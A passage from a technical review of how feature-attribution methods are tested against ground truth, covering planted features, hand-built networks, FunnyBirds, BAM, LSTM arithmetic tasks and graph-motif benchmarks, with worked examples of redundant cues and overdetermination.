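In the simplest dataset, the network's attention to articles was barely above the 7.9% expected by chance, which is their share of the words. In the third dataset, irrelevant articles received slightly more attention than relevant ones. One likely reason is that the network processes the review in both directions before it computes the attention weights, so the representation of a neighbouring word can already contain information about an article.

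Rationale models, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those words, did better. Zhou and colleagues tested one type trained by reinforcement learning and another trained with a continuous approximation of the selection. All versions exceeded 97% accuracy. When every article was relevant, both types selected articles almost perfectly while picking between 7% and 15% of the words, except for the continuous type at the lowest selection rate. It tended to pick the first few words of a review, which still included some articles.

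In the two harder datasets, the models selected almost nothing but articles, but the reinforcement-learning type in particular missed some relevant articles and picked irrelevant ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that both the relevant and the irrelevant articles mattered. The classifier receives the irrelevant articles, but its accuracy does not show whether it responds to them.

### Further checks on the trained model

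The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) praises the shortcut tests of Bastings and colleagues because, before scoring any method, they verify that the model uses the inserted words. The accuracy bound is one way to verify this, and four other checks can support it.

The simplest check is to test the model with the planted feature removed, which should lower its accuracy to about p. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a block of colour, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images. It then measures the difference in accuracy between test images without the block and test images that contain it as often as the training images did. Accuracy can also fall because the altered images look unusual, so it helps to add the feature to another class as well. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a patch to some training photographs of dogs, then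 tests the network on dogs without the patch and ships with it. Accuracy on both fell as more of the training dogs had the patch. The patch could also lower accuracy on ships by hiding part of the ship, which could be ruled out by counting how many patched ships the network classifies as dogs.

Removing a feature and then retraining tests whether the data contain information in that feature, rather than whether the original model relies on it. *GInX-Eval* (2023) does this for graphs and finds that the ground-truth edges contain crucial information, while the other edges are uninformative. This is good evidence that the ground-truth mask fits the data, but Akhavan Rahnama notes about retraining in general that the new model may not represent the original one.

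The opposite check is to keep the planted feature and scramble everything else, for example by taking the rest from another input. If the model ignores the rest, its score will stay the same. In the model with the score 10s + 9b, scrambling never changes a prediction, but it moves the score by 18 whenever the square changes colour, so this check detects a reliance on the square that the accuracy bound misses. The check works best when the program can redraw the whole input. Zhou and colleagues criticise an earlier test that cut a dog out of a photograph to isolate the background, because the dog-shaped hole still revealed the dog's presence.

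Researchers should also repeat the training with different random seeds, since models with the same accuracy can rely on different features, and attribution scores can vary too. In the beer reviews where only the first half was relevant, the first network placed all its attention on the relevant articles. Over 11 runs, the average share of attention on those articles was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, so a study that trained only one network could have reported a complete success.

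Finally, once it is established that the model relies on the planted feature, it makes sense to score attributions only on correct and confident predictions. This removes the few inputs where something else overrode that feature. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which tests models that combine images and text, uses a stricter filter that keeps only inputs where the prediction follows a planted shortcut despite contradictory evidence. This shows which cue the model followed on each input, but conflicting inputs may not be typical of the rest.

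### Does the score measure the model or the method?

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, argue that how well an attribution map agrees with a mask depends mainly on the model. They trained a network to detect diseases in chest X-rays and made two altered versions of it. For one, they trained it further with a penalty for attribution maps that differed from the area radiologists had marked. For the other, they reversed the mask, which pushed the map out of that area.

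They used Grad-CAM to explain all three networks. The hit rate is the share of images in which the highest point of the Grad-CAM map falls inside the mask. AUC measures how well a network separates patients with the disease from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Condition | Network | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
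| | Map pushed into the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Map pushed out of the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened central chest) | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Map pushed into the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Map pushed out of the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The attribution method and the masks were the same throughout, so the differences in hit rate came from the networks. Someone who tested Grad-CAM on only one network could have called it excellent or useless, depending on which network they chose. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such tests evaluate the combination of a model and an explanation method. The experiment does not show whether the further training changed the evidence the networks used or only the appearance of their Grad-CAM maps.

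They extend their warning to synthetic data, citing Faber and colleagues' finding that networks may not use the features planted for them. But synthetic data can be checked with the accuracy bound, which cannot be applied to the X-rays because nobody knows p, the accuracy a network could reach in detecting atelectasis from the area outside the radiologists' mask. With coin-toss labels, p is 0.5 by design, and the bound holds for any model, including one trained to produce misleading maps. If a researcher trained a network to shift attribution away from a planted feature and accuracy stayed at 97%, the network would still have to rely on that feature, and a map that gave the feature no attribution would be wrong. If the map instead gave the feature 60% of the attribution, the researcher would have to scramble the rest of the input to find out whether the other 40% was an error.

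## Taking the ground truth from the model itself

Tests on a trained model can show that it relies on the planted features, but they often don't show how much else it uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking the ground truth from the model instead of the dataset. They can write the model by hand, so that they know which features it uses. They can also train a model as usual, change one part of the input at a time and record how the output changes.

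### Classifiers written as formulas

*Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2021) used transparent classifiers, which follow explicit rules or formulas instead of learning from data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that this gives full control over the decision process but only suits attribution methods that work from a model's inputs and outputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, can't be applied to a formula because it needs the layers of a network.

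One of these classifiers is part of the software library teex, whose *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations* describes how it works. The program draws random points and generates a random expression in the features. The ground truth for a row is the expression's derivative at the drawn point closest to that row. The library then rescales each feature's values across all the rows explained together. In the library's example with four features, the first row has the ground truth (1, 1, 0.19, −0.30) in a batch of 100 rows, (1, 1, 1, −1) in a batch of ten, and (1, 1, 1, 1) alone, although the classifier is the same. The rescaled values show in which rows a feature matters most, but ranking the features within one row requires the original derivatives.

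### A network with hand-set weights

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a whole neural network by hand, so they could also test methods that need access to its layers. To show why this might be necessary, they first trained a network on two images. One image had a rectangle in the centre and another rectangle near the edge, and the second image had round objects in their place. The network classified both images correctly. Its accuracy stayed at 100% when it saw only the objects near the edge but fell to 50% when it saw only the central ones, so it had ignored the centre. The cues were redundant because either object identifies the class, so this result does not count against datasets with a single rationale.

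In their main task, the network has to decide which colour covers the most pixels. Each image contains patches in four different colours on a dark grey background. The network works in four steps:

1. A unit I_N outputs 1 if a whole number equals N and 0 otherwise. Three such units check a pixel's red, green and blue values.
2. A colour detector computes max(0, I_R + I_G + I_B − 2), which is 1 only if all three values match the target colour.
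3. Convolutional layers add up the detections, so each colour's score is its number of pixels.
4. A softmax function converts the four scores into probabilities.

The ground truth is 1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of the other three colours, and 0 for the background. A method passes if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reaches 0.5. The main results were:

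- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed only when the sign did not count.
- LIME passed or failed depending on the algorithm that divided the image into segments.
- Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when their baseline was the exact background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed with black, (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same.
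- Grad-CAM passed when only the winning colour counted and the mask was blurred to match its coarse maps.

A second hand-set network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder when that count is divided by 30. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation were almost perfect on it. The usual black baseline suits this task because the background is black.

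Integrated gradients with a black baseline fails the test, but its attributions may not be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the colour-counting network extra channels that respond to any colour other than the four targets and the background, and connected them at random to the later layers. This imitates the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. A black image activates these channels at every pixel, so the output depends on the background being grey rather than black. Integrated gradients explains the difference between the image and the baseline, so some attribution to the background is correct.

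Knowing every weight also does not determine how much each pixel contributed. Suppose the four colours cover 500, 490, 400 and 300 pixels. The winning colour has a probability of 0.99995. Removing one of its pixels lowers this by about 0.00008, and removing a pixel of the second colour raises it by about 0.00003. Removing a pixel of the third colour has almost no effect, because that colour is 100 pixels behind. The ground truth still gives the second and third colours the same value of −1, so it correctly shows the direction of each colour's effect on the probability but not the size.

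#### Checking the tests that alter the input

A network with known weights can also help evaluate other tests of attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by their agreement with the ground truth, then by three common scores that don't require it. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image in order of importance, and Deletion removes them in that order. Sensitivity-N removes random groups of pixels and compares the change in output with the group's total attribution. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the ground truth.

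| Score | Network reacts to unfamiliar colours | Network ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

All three scores replace pixels with black, a colour unfamiliar to the network. Eight methods are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, but all three fell when the network reacted to the replacement colour. An intervention is more trustworthy if the altered input resembles the model's training data.

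### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds* (2023), met this condition by training on altered images. They built the dataset as follows:

1. They modelled 4 beaks, 3 types of eyes, 4 types of feet, 9 tails and 6 types of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations. They picked 50 at random as the species, or classes.
2. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints.
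3. In half of the training images, they removed between zero and five parts at random. The program redraws the scene without the part, so no hole remains.
4. An incomplete bird can fit several species, so they split the training target equally among all the species that have the remaining parts.

To measure how important a beak is to a trained network, a researcher renders the same scene without the beak and records how far the score for the bird's class falls. Images with all five parts removed could not be classified better than chance, so the background does not reveal the species.

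Hesse and colleagues combine their measures into three scores between 0 and 1:

- Completeness asks whether the parts that a method marks as important are enough for the prediction, and whether removing them changes it. Marking unimportant parts lowers the score.
- Correctness compares the order of the parts by attribution with their order by actual effect. No correlation gives 0.5.
- Contrastivity asks whether the attributions for two other species highlight the parts that each of those species shares with the bird.

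Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, had the best average of the three scores, at 0.90. Among the methods that work with any network, integrated gradients did best on average, scoring 0.81 to 0.85. Grad-CAM scored 0.86 on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, but only 0.66 on ViT-B/16, a transformer. LIME scored about 0.3 because they used it to produce yes-or-no maps, which automatically get zero for correctness and contrastivity. Its completeness was similar to that of integrated gradients.

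All the methods were weakest on correctness. The detailed results in *FunnyBirds* give the average rank correlations below, converted back from the scale of 0 to 1. RISE covers the image with random masks and credits the areas that are visible when the output is high.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
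| InputXGradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods fail to convey relative importance, or that one score per part is too simple a summary of the network.

*FunnyBirds* requires images that a program can redraw. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) applies a similar test to networks trained on ImageNet photographs, again deleting one feature at a time while keeping the images similar to those used in training. It ranked 23 attribution methods. Models designed to be explainable again did much better than standard ones, and integrated gradients could outperform both class activation maps and methods that alter the input.

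### Interchangeable parts

Removing one part at a time can make important parts look irrelevant. The table shows how far the outputs of three simple models fall from 1 when a researcher removes parts A and B.

| Model | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both parts are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, both parts get an importance of zero, just as two irrelevant parts would, so a correct attribution that gives each part half the credit would count as wrong. This is the model-side version of overdetermination. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which real networks may not do.

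The problem probably affects many of their birds. Each combination of parts has 21 neighbours that differ from it in one part. If 50 of the 2,592 combinations are chosen at random, about two thirds of the species will have no such neighbour among the other 49. Any four parts are enough to identify one of these species, so the training target still gives it a probability of 1 when one part is missing. If a network fitted these targets perfectly, removing any one part would not lower the probability. Hesse and colleagues measure the score before it is converted into a probability. This score can still fall, but the order of the parts then depends on differences that do not affect the prediction, which could explain some of the low correlations.

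A simple check is to remove all the parts with near-zero importance at once. If the output changes, at least one of them was relevant. With five parts, a researcher can test every combination, which takes 32 versions of each image, or 16,000 for the whole test set. The networks were already trained on birds with any number of parts missing.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which studies language models, also removes whole sets of sources. It predicts the effect of removing each set by adding up the attribution scores in that set. The final score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. For the model in which either part is enough, scores of 0.5 each give predicted effects of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for removing A, B and both. The actual effects are 0, 0 and 1, which have the same order, so the correlation is 1. Giving all the credit to A predicts 1, 0 and 1,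 for a correlation of 0.5.

### From birds to silhouettes, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach of *FunnyBirds* to three other kinds of data:

- Binary images: they turned the birds into white silhouettes on black. Some species differ only in colour, so 47 of the 50 classes remained. Removing a part means setting its pixels to black.
- Time series: they followed the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance of each point from the centre, which gives a series of up to 1,251 steps. They removed a part from the image and then traced the outline again.
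- Tables: they used a weighted sine rule with three features and lowered one feature at a time by a small step.

The models' F1 scores were 0.89 for images, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the low score on time series does not matter, because the interventions measure what the model does. They are right in principle, and measuring the model's behavior is an advantage over using masks based on the label rule.

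Their main measure is the overlap between an attribution and the ground truth, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the averages. T-SHAP is a version of SHAP that treats whole stretches of a series as features, and LORE fits a decision tree to rows similar to the one it explains.

| Method | Binary images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | not tested | 0.636 |
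| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |
| T-SHAP, fixed windows | not tested | 0.424 | not tested |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | not tested | 0.386 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.784 |

On binary images, LIME ranks last by overlap, at 0.293, but first, at 0.932, on a second metric that measures how well the attribution scores separate relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones. Chance level on this metric is 0.5. KernelSHAP scored 0.848, and the other four methods scored between 0.500 and 0.573. Both LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background. LIME therefore locates the bird but does not distribute attribution correctly among its parts.

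The averages also hide large differences between images. The plain gradient's overlap has a mean of 0.378 and a standard deviation of 0.427. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible standard deviation for this mean is 0.485, so the scores for many images must be close to 0 or 1. The gradient was therefore very good on some images and very bad on others. LIME's standard deviation is only 0.164, and it was mediocre on most images.

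Removing a part from a silhouette or outline disturbs the rest of the input more than removing it from the original bird. Where a wing lies in front of the body, setting its pixels to black also cuts a piece out of the body. Removing a tail can shorten the outline, which moves every later point to an earlier time step. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed so that the distances remain comparable, but this does not prevent the shift. The measured change in output can therefore include effects other than the loss of the part.

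### A step of one hundredth

The plain gradient's score of 0.980 on tables stands out. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the generally higher scores there to the simplicity of the data, but their published equations suggest a more specific reason for the gradient's lead. Each feature can take the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The intervention lowers a feature by one of these steps, so its importance is

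g_j = f(x) − f(x with x_j lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × ∂f/∂x_j.

This is almost the derivative times a constant, and the constant disappears when the scores are scaled to add up to 1. The gradient method therefore computes nearly the same quantity as the ground truth, so its high score follows largely from how the ground truth is defined.

A single row shows how much this matters. The label is 1 if 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) is greater than 0.6. At x = (0.9, 0.3, 0.2), the sum is 0.646. The table shows each feature's share of the total effect on this sum.

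| Calculation | x₁ = 0.9 | x₂ = 0.3 | x₃ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the feature by 0.01 | 19% | 53% | 28% |
| Gradient | 19% | 53% | 28% |
| Set the feature to 0 | 76% | 18% | 6% |

The first feature contributes most of the sum, but its sine curve is almost flat at 0.9, so a small step in that feature barely changes the sum. Integrated gradients and Shapley values relative to zero both give the shares in the last row. These shares have an overlap of only 0.43 with the one-step ground truth, even though they describe exactly the effect of setting each feature to zero. In the experiment, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME all used zero as their reference value, so their lower scores are weak evidence against them.

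In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for linear models, using the Deletion score. The best methods are gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion if the test replaces features with zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad if it adds uniform random noise to them. This is because setting x_j to zero changes a linear model's output by x_j times its weight, whereas the effect of adding noise depends on the weight but not on x_j.

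They found similar instability in a real network when they tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking by Deletion depended strongly on what replaced the removed pixels. None of the usual replacements both removed information effectively and kept the images similar to those the network was trained on.

Requiring altered inputs to resemble the training data still doesn't determine which alteration to use. Suppose a model gives label 1 if an image contains a red circle and label 0 otherwise, and some of its training images have no circle. For an image with a blue circle, erasing the circle leaves the label unchanged, but recolouring it red changes the label. Both altered images resemble training images, so whether the circle counts as relevant depends on whether the question is about its presence or its colour.

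### The cost of knowing the answer

Hand-built networks may not resemble trained ones. Zhang and colleagues' colour detector outputs 1 for the exact target colour and 0 if the red value is off by one level out of 255. A trained network would usually respond more gradually and combine many overlapping cues. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they present their results as a sanity check. They did not test transformers. A method that fails on a hand-built network is not reliable for every network, but the failure does not show how often the method would go wrong on trained ones, and passing shows even less about its reliability.

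Interventions work on trained networks, but the training has to include altered inputs, which can change what the network learns. A network trained on many images of birds without beaks may learn to rely on several parts of the bird, so its attributions may differ from those of a network trained only on complete birds.

The choice of intervention has to depend on the question the attribution is meant to answer. A bank customer who wants to know how a slightly higher income would affect a loan decision needs a small step, while a doctor who asks whether a tumour affected a diagnosis needs to compare the image with one that has no tumour. If the question is open, a researcher can report results for several interventions. In the tabular test, also setting each feature to zero would take only three more predictions per row and show how much of the gradient's lead depends on the small step.

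## Finding the second rationale in existing benchmarks

DFKI's catalogue lists five works that do not always meet the single-rationale condition, but it does not give reasons. One is the set of Boolean tables by Tritscher and colleagues. The other four use captioned photographs, objects pasted into scenes, sequences of numbers, and graphs. A second rationale can enter such data in two ways, and each needs a different remedy.

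### Redundant cues and overdetermination

Suppose a table has two identical columns, A and B, and the label equals both. Every model of the form f = wA + (1 − w)B then gives the right label in every row. In a row where A and B are 1, A contributes w to the output and B contributes 1 − w. Because the model is linear, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give these shares when the baseline is zero. If the mask marks only A, a correct attribution has a mass accuracy of w. For w = 0.3, a researcher would see a score of 30% and blame the method for assigning 70% to B, even though the model took that share from B.

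The random starting weights can determine w. Suppose the model has weights a and b and learns by gradient descent. Its prediction in every row depends only on a + b, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and a − b stays constant. Training that starts at a = 0.2 and b = −0.2 ends at a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. Swapping the starting values swaps the final weights. The two models have the same training data and accuracy, but their correct attributions differ.

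Overdetermination can occur without correlation. If A and B are independent and the label is A OR B, every perfectly accurate model gives the same outputs on all four inputs. Every such model must use both columns, because a model that ignored B would be wrong on (0, 1). This does not determine how an attribution should divide the credit in the row (1, 1). Shapley values with a zero baseline give each column 0.5, and occlusion gives each column 0.

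| | Redundant cues | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|
| Example | B is a copy of A | The label is A OR B, and both are 1 |
| Extent | The whole dataset | Single inputs |
| Can accurate models use different columns? | Yes | No |
| Effect of changing A alone | The output changes by w | None |
| Remedy in the data | Add inputs in which A and B differ | Leave the affected inputs out of the scoring |

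### Toy Color

The corners and the top row of the Toy Color images are redundant cues by design. Ross and colleagues switched their network from the corner rule to the top-row rule by penalizing its sensitivity to the corners. Applying the penalty to 50 images, or 0.2% of the dataset, was enough when every training batch included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also turned the penalty into a search for further rationales:

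1. They trained a network without a penalty.
2. For each image, they marked the inputs whose gradient was at least 67% as large as the largest one.
3. They trained a new network with a penalty on its gradients at the marked inputs.
4. They added the inputs that the new network relied on to the marked ones and trained again.

The first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third did no better than guessing, which suggests there was no third rule. Ross and colleagues warn that the third network's accuracy may be misleading, because they had to make its penalty 1,000 times stronger. The search can also miss a rationale that shares features with one already found, since the penalty covers the shared features too.

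Class 2 images are also overdetermined. Their four corners are not all the same colour, so at least three pairs of corners differ, and any one of these pairs is enough to prove that the corners do not all match. A network that follows the corner rule may therefore recognise a class 2 image from one such pair, and an attribution that marks only those two corners may be correct.

### Photographs with captions

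In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers to test TCAV, their method for measuring how strongly a class score responds to a concept such as stripes. They trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. At 0% noise, every photograph of a cab has the word "cab" at the bottom. At 30%, a random word such as "rabbit" replaces the correct caption in 30% of the photographs.

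At 0% noise, the picture and the caption are redundant cues, and at 100%, only the picture is informative. At levels in between, the number of rationales depends on whether the random words can be names of other classes. If they can't, a correct caption still determines the label, so every image with a correct caption has two rationales. If they can, a cab may carry the caption "zebra", so no caption is sufficient and the picture is the only rationale.

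Kim and colleagues checked which cue each network used by testing it on photographs without captions. They took high accuracy as a sign that the network relied on the picture. By this measure, all four networks used mainly the picture for cabs. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption, and the picture became more important as the noise increased. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

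The caption-free test shows that the picture is enough for the network to classify correctly, but not that the picture matters more than the caption. Suppose there are two classes and a network computes the score 0.6c + 0.4p, where the caption c and the picture p are each 1 or −1 depending on the class they indicate. Without a caption, c is 0 and the picture gives the right answer every time. When there is a caption, it contributes 60% of the score. Photographs with wrong captions would reveal this, because the network would predict the class the caption indicates.

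Kim and colleagues then showed attribution maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to 50 online workers, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is good evidence that people struggle to read such maps, but weaker evidence about the attributions themselves, because Kim and colleagues did not add up the scores inside the caption, and the caption-free test may sometimes have identified the wrong cue as more important.

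### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduced BAM, a benchmark made by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks at random positions in photographs of scenes. It has 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations of ten object classes and ten scene classes. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

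Because every object appears equally often in every scene, the object reveals nothing about the scene. The networks' accuracy confirms this:

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The main dataset therefore has one rationale per label if the whole object and the whole scene each count as one feature. If each pixel counts as a feature, a label may have more than one rationale, because a bedroom may be recognisable from either the bed or the wardrobe.

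A second set of images does contain redundant cues. Yang and Kim trained ten more scene networks, pasting a dog into every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. In the first network's training data, only bamboo forests contain dogs, so either the dog or the bamboo is enough to identify the class. In the ninth network's data, nine classes contain dogs, so the absence of a dog identifies the tenth.

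Yang and Kim removed the dog from test images of bamboo forests to measure how much the networks relied on it. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points when one to six classes had a dog, and changed by at most two points when seven or more did. The first network was still right on 78% of the images without the dog, so the bamboo was usually enough. The fall probably combines two effects, because these networks had never seen a bamboo forest without a dog and could have learned to treat a dog as evidence for the class and its absence as evidence against it.

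Yang and Kim acknowledge that the set of important features may not be unique. They therefore test only relative importance, such as whether a method gives the dog more attribution in a network that relies on it more. In the two-column example, this means checking that A gets more attribution in a model with w = 0.8 than in one with w = 0.3, which doesn't require knowing the exact values of w. Grad-CAM's attributions closely followed the fall in accuracy. Guided backpropagation's attributions hardly changed between networks and highlighted the dog's edges even when the dog was in every class.

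A second measure compares the attribution on a pasted object with the attribution on the scenery it covers. In 86.7% of correctly classified images, removing the object raised the scene network's confidence, so the object should usually get less attribution than the scenery. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on this measure.

For a third measure, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it barely changed the network's output. Most methods other than those two still gave the region much more attribution in over 80% of images. This result is harder to interpret because Yang and Kim counted only positive attribution, and the adjusted dog may contain evidence for and against the class, which cancels out. A correct attribution would then put positive scores on the dog even though the output barely changes.

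### Numbers in a sequence

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a sequence. Each time step is a pair of values. At the two steps that hold the numbers to add or subtract, the number is the first value and the second is zero. At all other steps, the first value is zero and the second is a number that the network has to ignore. For example, the sequence (0, 0.9), (0.7, 0), (0, 0.6), (0.5, 0) has the sum 1.2 and the difference 0.2.

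Earlier versions of the task used markers to indicate which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues left them out because it was unclear how much attribution a marker should receive. They call their version a "minimal and unambiguous test" and do not report a second rationale.

The uniqueness test supports them if each time step counts as one feature. Changing the number at either planted step alters the answer, but changing any other single step does not, because the program always plants exactly two numbers. N(x) therefore consists of the two planted steps. These are enough to determine the answer, so each sequence has one rationale.

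Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks on each task, all with very small errors. The table shows the average share of attribution on the two planted steps. The test sequences have 13 or 14 steps, so spreading attribution evenly would put about 15% on those two. Contextual decomposition splits the network's internal state into the contribution of one step and the contribution of all the others. The two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) differ in how they treat the gates, the parts of an LSTM that control how much information passes through.

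| Method | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, no attribution to gates | 99.95% | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% |
| LRP, proportional attribution to gates | 18.1% | 15.0% |

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) assign no relevance to the gates, on the grounds that gates are meant to control information rather than carry it. The results fit this view, although training does not force a network to keep these roles separate.

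Occlusion may do poorly on subtraction because the planted steps carry a redundant cue. Arras and colleagues suggest that the network gets confused when one of the two numbers is missing. That could distort the planted steps' scores, but it does not explain why the other steps receive about 75% of the attribution. The network can recognise a planted step by the number in first place or by the zero in second place. In the subtraction task, all the numbers lie between 0.5 and 1, so a zero in second place is easy to detect. If the network uses this cue, occluding an irrelevant step would make it look like a planted one, because occlusion sets both values to zero. In the addition task, the numbers can be negative or positive, so zero lies in the middle of their range and is harder to use as a cue.

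If this explanation is right, occlusion correctly measures how the network responds to an input that was not in its training data. Replacing the irrelevant numbers with others from the same range, instead of zeros, would test the explanation.

### Motifs planted in graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In each layer of a graph neural network, every node combines its own information with that of its neighbours. In 2019, Ying and colleagues introduced GNNExplainer, the first attribution method made specifically for these networks. It searches for a small subgraph that accounts for a network's prediction.

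*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes how Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on random graphs with planted motifs, which are small fixed patterns such as a five-node "house". A node's class depends on its role, such as whether it belongs to the roof of a house or to the random base graph. The mask marks the whole motif. Many later methods used the same datasets or close variants, including some that classify whole graphs.

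#### Counting edges instead of finding shapes

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a second rationale in three of four graph-classification benchmarks. The intended rationale is the motif, but the average number of edges per node, called the average degree, also separates the classes perfectly:

| Dataset | Class 0 | Class 1 | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
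|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | Five-node cycle | House | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| BA2grid | No motif | 3 × 3 grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| GridHouse | Grid or house | Grid and house | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | Blue house | Green house | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

They trained three types of network on each dataset, and the best network of each type classified every graph correctly. They then compared attributions with two masks to find out which rationale the networks used. One mask covers the motif, and the other covers all nodes with more than three edges, which raise the average. The table gives the results for class activation maps. A score of 1 means the map ranks every node in the mask above every other node, and 0.5 is chance. GESN keeps its internal weights at their random starting values, whereas GIN and GC learn theirs.

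| Dataset | Network | Motif mask | High-degree mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | GESN | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| | GIN | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| | GC | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.806 | 1.000 |
| | GIN | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| | GC | 1.000 | 0.731 |
| GridHouse | GESN | 0.696 | 1.000 |
| | GIN | 0.903 | 0.847 |
| | GC | 0.953 | 0.900 |

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned to use the degree, while GIN and GC learned to use the motifs. The evidence for GESN is fairly strong, because integrated gradients also matched the high-degree mask, with scores of at least 0.987. For the other two networks, the methods give conflicting results. On BA2grid, integrated gradients for GIN matched the high-degree mask perfectly but scored only 0.863 on the motif mask. Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that integrated gradients favours high-degree nodes when the nodes have no informative features,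 as in these three datasets.

The high-degree mask is also only one possible choice, because every node contributes to the average degree. Using attribution methods to find out what a network relies on is circular if the aim is to test those methods. An intervention would avoid this. In BA2Motif, for example, a researcher could add an edge between two distant nodes of the base graph, which would raise the average degree of a cycle graph to 2.08 without creating a house. The prediction would change if the network relies on the number of edges, but not if it relies on the presence of a house.

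#### Part of the house is enough

Even a network that detects shapes can classify a graph without using the whole house. The house is a square with a triangular roof that shares the square's top edge, giving five nodes and six edges. Removing the shared edge leaves a five-node cycle, which is the other motif in BA2Motif.

The average degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes. The values 2.00 and 2.08 fit graphs of 25 nodes with 25 and 26 edges. If one edge links the five-node motif to the base graph, the base has 20 nodes and 19 edges. A connected graph with one fewer edge than nodes has no closed loops, so any triangle or square in the data must belong to a house.

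A house graph therefore has at least two rationales, the three edges of the triangle and the four edges of the square, so it fails the uniqueness test. Removing the shared edge turns the graph into a cycle graph, so this edge is in N(x), but a single edge is not enough to identify a house because cycle graphs have edges too. For a network that detects triangles, a correct attribution would mark only half of the edges in the mask.

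#### Pitfalls in comparing with a mask

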